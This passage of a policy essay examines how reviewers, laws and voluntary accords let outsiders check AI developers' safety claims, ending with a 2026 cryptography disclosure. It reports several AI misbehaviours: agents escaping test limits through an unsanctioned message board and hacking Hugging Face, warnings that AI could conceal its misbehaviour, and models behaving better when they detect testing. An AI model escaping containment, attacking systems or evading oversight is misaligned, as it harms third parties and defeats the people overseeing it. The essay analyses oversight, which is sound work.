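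Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to fix problems, although Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is less useful as a check on OpenAI's safety claims because Goodfire would be judging models it had helped to fix.

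OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A short delay while engineers repair a weakness is reasonable, but OpenAI replaces its leading models every few months, so a long delay could hold back findings until the model they describe has been replaced.

### Investigating the agents that attacked Hugging Face

METR also investigated a July 2026 accident in which agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents escaped the limits of their test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the House of Commons science committee to the British minister for AI. In August, METR published a brief investigation of the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration.

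Hugging Face could search its own systems for traces of an intruder, but studying how the agents reasoned and worked together almost certainly required records from OpenAI. On 28 July, before its report came out, METR published a proposal setting out the questions that an investigation of this kind should answer, the access it might require and how investigators should share their findings. Readers could then check the investigation against the proposal.

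Such an audit has to cover more than the agents' actions, which would show that the agents had attacked a company but not why. Different motives would call for different repairs, and even the agents' written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why they acted. In October METR warned that AI systems could start covering up their misbehavior, and argued that companies should treat the tools that record what agents do as critical to security. Sandia's investigators had to interpret burned and broken parts at Goldsboro, but the bomb could not deliberately conceal what had happened.

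Outsiders knew to ask about this incident because it had a victim outside OpenAI. If the agents had attacked only the company's computers, the public might have heard nothing, just as it heard nothing about bombs that came off aircraft with their switches in the wrong position. In the House of Commons letter, the committee's chair asked the minister what reporting requirements apply to such incidents.

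### How much access an audit needs

Until recently, outside testers usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. For example, when METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff (METR, 2026). It could also run the model for ten business days and see its reasoning. That access is enough to notice if a model is far more capable than its developer has said, but not to check whether the 212 scores are right or what the model has been doing inside the company.

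Apollo gives three reasons why testing the final model is inadequate. The worst failures may happen during internal use. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every place agents run and what staff do after an alarm. A model that detects that it is being tested may also behave better than usual during the test. Apollo argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

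Apollo concludes from this that assessors need the same access as employees. It has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded assessments. The Hugging Face case still supports at least the need for access before release, and METR had made a similar argument in January 2025, long before the break-in. But seven weeks after calling for employee-level access, Apollo accepted a pilot at OpenAI under what it calls "scoped rules of access". Assessors evidently take the access they can get, so they may have had less access for an audit than they consider necessary.

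The timing of a review matters as well as its depth. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to assess whole companies and to be repeated at intervals, so that a company could not escape review by keeping a dangerous model in-house. However, METR could disclose only the non-public facts that each company approved.

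Giving reviewers more access does not make weak evidence stronger. METR could read everything it wanted about Anthropic's staff survey in the spring, but the survey was still too weak to support the claim based on it. Reviewers with security clearances had the same difficulty with the older nuclear weapons. When a reviewer reports that a claim is unproven, it's worth asking whether the cause is secrecy or weak evidence.

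### Who picks, who pays and who redacts

An outsider who can't see the evidence can still examine the terms on which a reviewer saw it. The table compares three of these arrangements on five questions.

| | METR on Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR inside Anthropic | Transluce inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewer? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each member of staff |
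| Who pays? | No payment | No payment, but free use of Anthropic's models | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| What can the reviewer see? | The model for ten business days, test scores and answers to questions | Internal data, forecasts and staff over eleven weeks | Selected models, tests and documents for six weeks |
| Who controls the text? | Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version | METR, except that Anthropic could redact non-public information | Transluce, except for redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models |
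| May the reviewer say that a cut matters? | METR disclosed that Anthropic could edit the text | Yes | Yes |

The developer chose the reviewer every time, and it can also choose not to have one. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. A company that picks its own reviewer may pick a lenient one, or a reviewer may go easy to be invited back. METR's record offers some reassurance. It said publicly in May that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, and by August it had more access than before. But none of METR's findings has yet required Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model, which would test the relationship much more.

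METR and Transluce depend on AI developers for access rather than money. Both refused payment from the companies for this work, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but donors cannot provide access. OpenAI's approval of individual staff is a reasonable security check, but OpenAI could also use it to keep out a known critic. Transluce's terms allow screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If applied honestly, those grounds would not exclude someone for harshly criticizing OpenAI.

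The last question in the table is the most useful to readers. METR's statement that Anthropic cut most of the best evidence changes how much weight anyone should give the published part. Without the right to say so, METR would have had to publish a thin case that looked complete, or nothing. People who read the Pentagon's accident summaries in 1981 were not told that the important part was missing.

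### A committee asks for the full report

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). She repeated that the omitted material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She also conceded the main objection, that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

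The same day, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked again, this time for a confidential copy. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee responsible for scrutinizing AI.

Byrne's second letter exposes a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Publication would help rivals, but letting a few legislators read a copy in private would not, unless one of them leaked it. Anthropic might reasonably worry about a leak, or about other parliaments making the same request, but White's letter mentions neither. Congress's Joint Committee had a legal right to be kept informed when it received Sandia's Goldsboro analysis in 1961, whereas Byrne wrote his letter as a request and gave Anthropic until 11 December to answer.

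## What governments require AI developers to disclose

Liam Byrne could only ask Anthropic for METR's full report, but California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to disclose some of their safety evidence. Officials receive most of the detail, while the public gets summaries and redacted documents. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary agreements and has published little about how they work.

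### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An equally capable model trained more efficiently could fall below that threshold. The law's strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), lists four main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before they release a new frontier model, send the state's Office of Emergency Services assessments of catastrophic risk, and tell the same office about critical safety incidents.

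The framework must cover risks from a company's internal use of its models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. They must describe what they cut and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. State lawyers who suspected a company of hiding something could then compare the two versions.

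Incident reports go only to officials. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the report needs only "a short and plain statement" of what happened and a few details, such as why it counts as a critical safety incident. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), notes that the reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist can't request them the way Eric Schlosser requested the military's accident record.

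State officials can choose whether to pass the reports to the legislature. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of incidents without identifying the companies.

The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 highlights its "enhanced whistleblower protections", which cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate, but SB 53 does not protect them if they go to a newspaper. That gap could matter, since the SRAM-A missile came off alert only after the dispute reached the press.

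New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and in March 2026 signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and, as Davis Polk notes, adhere to it. They will also have to report incidents within 72 hours.

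MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts. But the act gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write further rules, so New York may eventually require more than California does.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it give the AI Office their full safety framework and a full report on each model's risks and safeguards.

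The public may get much less. Under the code, developers publish summaries of these documents only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they initially decide what is necessary. They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. EU residents can ask the Commission for documents it holds, but it can refuse in order to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

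The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

One early dispute is over the AI Act's exemption for research. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the AI Office could receive a thorough report on a released model but have no right to evidence about dangerous tests earlier in its development. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations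 of both companies, perhaps before the end of the month.

### Which incidents count

As with Broken Arrows, the organization that had the incident is the first to decide whether it meets the definition. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require death, injury or actual catastrophic harm. The fourth is a kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody as far as is known, so it would probably count only under the fourth, and OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived the company. Before the amendments, New York's legislature had passed a broader definition that could also cover a critical failure of a company's controls. The EU's definition depends mostly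 on harm, and the code of practice calls for data on near misses only if they seem connected to a serious incident. California lets members of the public report incidents, a role outsiders never had in compiling the Pentagon's list, but few of them will see what happens inside a company.

### Secret government tests

In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the federal government access to the strongest AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October, calls the result a licensing system in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the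 government's request. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

How much the public can learn from a secret test depends on how much more often the test stops dangerous models than safe ones. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and the test stops 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the safe ones. Then 20 dangerous models and 810 safe ones reach the public, so about 2.4 percent of released models are dangerous, down from 10 percent. But if the test stops safe and dangerous models equally often, the share stays at 10 percent. Someone who knows only that the government tested a model can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

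The withdrawal in June is some evidence that the framework matters, because it shows that officials are willing to stop a model, but it doesn't show that they stop the right ones. It is also unclear from the dates whether Anthropic changed its models before they returned or officials changed their minds. Without revealing any model's weaknesses, the administration could publish the kinds of harm it tests for and the number of models it has held back.

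### The White House accord

In September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for all AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines at first. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to the following dates:

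- **31 December 2026:** Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- **31 January 2027:** Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies only have to hire their auditors by the end of December, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Each company also sets its own standards, so it could choose an easy one and pass the audit. Carl Walske, by contrast, set the same numerical limits for every new American warhead. None of the commitments requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

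Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would benefit if companies had to use accredited auditors. The question is still a good one, because companies choose their auditors and the public may never see the auditors' work.

| Route | What officials get | What the public gets | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Incident reports and assessments of risk from internal use | Redacted frameworks, model reports, and a yearly incident summary from 2027 | In force |
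| RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours | Safety frameworks | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | Full frameworks, model reports and serious incident reports | Summaries, where necessary | In force, with fines possible since August |
| June executive order | Access to models before release | Almost nothing so far | Voluntary on paper |
| White House accord | No reports specified in the published commitments | A roadmap for safety controls | Voluntary, first deadline 31 December |

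### The cryptography warning

A week of announcements in December 2026 shows what the public can learn when a company and a government both keep the evidence secret. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American secrets and collects foreign ones, told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. This encryption is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The NSA (2026) wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and that these discoveries, together with existing worries about quantum computers, presented a "significant threat".

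The same day, the agency and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Both statements can be true, although *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presented them as a disagreement inside the government. A threat could be immediate for a few valuable targets, or widespread in several years, without being both at once.

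On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and "valid" and that there was "no immediate threat". Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels.

Two days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies said their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and that they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

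| Question | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|
| Is the weakness real? | Almost certainly |
| What does it affect? | Some encryption in current use, but nobody has named the algorithms |
| Is that encryption weakened or broken? | Unknown |
| Who could exploit it? | Probably not ordinary criminals, in Whitehouse's view, but he did not rule out governments |
| When could it do harm? | Not immediately, according to everyone who has spoken officially, but nobody has given a date |
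| Are the replacements safe? | They don't share this weakness, but they could have others |

OpenAI and Anthropic said their findings "do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards", which the National Institute of Standards and Technology sets. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on two post-quantum algorithms. One was ML-KEM, which the NSA has announced no plans to abandon (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Outside cryptographers thought the attack impractical, and the joint statement mentioned it separately. Still, someone who remembered only the sentence about the standards could conclude that AI had found nothing wrong with the new encryption.

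The agreement among the companies and the two governments is also weaker evidence than it looks. The companies consulted the US government on "what to disclose and when", and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes coordinated statements from both. Britain got its information from the NSA. Whitehouse spoke before the companies did, so he confirmed the US government's warning, not the companies' statement. His agency has the expertise to check the mathematics, and his word "valid" suggests that it did, but Martin's report does not describe any check.

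The companies' actions may be better evidence than their statements. They now plan to replace their own encryption by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, which is expensive and suggests that they take the weakness seriously. The British agency has kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems. The companies may be more attractive targets, or they may be more worried.

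In July 2026, Anthropic published attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that they affected no production systems. Anthropic's decision to withhold the new weakness suggests that it is closer to practical use, although the government's wishes may also explain the decision.

The companies could show that the weakness is real without revealing their method. If they could fully break an algorithm, they could decrypt a message prepared by an outsider. If they had only found a faster but still impractical attack, they could in principle give a zero-knowledge proof that the mathematics is correct. However, there is little doubt that the weakness is real, and neither demonstration could show that it is no immediate threat, because that depends on what other people know and how much computing power they have.

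The companies could at least publish a hash of their findings, so that readers could later check whether the reassurance was fair. Their statement includes neither a hash nor a date for publishing the methods.

### Investors and courts

A company that misleads the public about safety may face no penalty. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but Wilson Sonsini notes that the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably be exempt even if the company's private estimate were just below 2.

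Securities law is stricter. A company selling shares to the public must file a registration statement, and if the statement contains an important falsehood, or leaves out something needed to keep it from being misleading, investors who lose money can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic want to persuade investors that their businesses are growing fast while assuring governments that their models are not too dangerous.

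On 10 November, five days after METR published its reviews, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated research in its safety policy, "based on what we expect from future models". The company now had a legal reason to be careful about what it left out, though the timing doesn't prove that METR or the securities lawyers prompted the disclosure.

This check protects investors, however, and a danger to other people matters to investors mainly if it could cost the company money. Filings also list so many possible harms that readers can't easily tell which ones the company expects.

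Lawsuits can reveal more because they can force a company to hand over internal records. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Whether it was foreseeable depends largely on what OpenAI's staff knew and when, so the state has good reason to demand monitoring logs, internal messages and sworn testimony. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI admitted in an August report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. The records might show how much sooner it could have reacted and whether anyone ignored a warning.

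The public may still not see the records. Courts often let companies share sensitive records with the other side on condition that they stay confidential, and the case could settle before any of them come up at trial. The suit might also make companies less candid, since opponents could quote in court a company's public admission that it was slow.

A private company has fewer ways to keep evidence out of court than the military does. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a B-29 crash from the widows of three civilians who died. The report became public decades later. It described maintenance failures but revealed nothing important about the secret equipment aboard.

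### Objections to wider disclosure

Developers' main objection to public disclosure is that detailed safety evidence would help their competitors. Confidential reports to officials, as in California and the EU, largely address this. But the public then has to trust officials to understand the reports and act on them. In the nuclear case, officials took years to act on Sandia's warnings about weapon safety.

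Some objections are about cost. Governor Hochul complained that New York's original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the Trump administration wants a single federal law instead of differing state laws. The amendments that aligned New York's law with California's resolved much of the problem. A company subject to both states' deadlines can follow the shorter one.

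Publishing incident counts could also penalize careful companies, because a developer that monitors its agents closely will find more problems than one that doesn't. Since 1976, American aviation has partly addressed this problem by letting pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which publishes the reports without names and can help shield those who file them from penalties. A similar system for AI could collect reports of near misses that don't meet the legal definitions.

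Security officials have a stronger case for withholding an unfixed flaw. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, so publishing the new attacks could expose old secrets as well as future ones. But Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American labs "are not the only research labs". If others can make the same discoveries, secrecy only gives people an unknown amount of extra time to replace the old encryption.

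Officials also worry about panic. One told Caputo and colleagues that "People don't need to hoard food". But the silence also caused some alarm. Johnson describes speculation that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. If the weakness is serious, a full account might have made the price fall further. Disclosing a narrower fact could have helped, such as that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, which the Financial Times reported.

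*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) proposes that the government brief outside cryptographers on the weakness and let them discuss it publicly, with NIST speaking for the government instead of the NSA. The cryptographers could say how serious the weakness is without describing the attack, much as the Drell panel did for nuclear weapons. One of the people briefed might leak the secret. But the NSA has an interest in breaking foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so its reassurance would be more convincing if experts without that interest had checked it.
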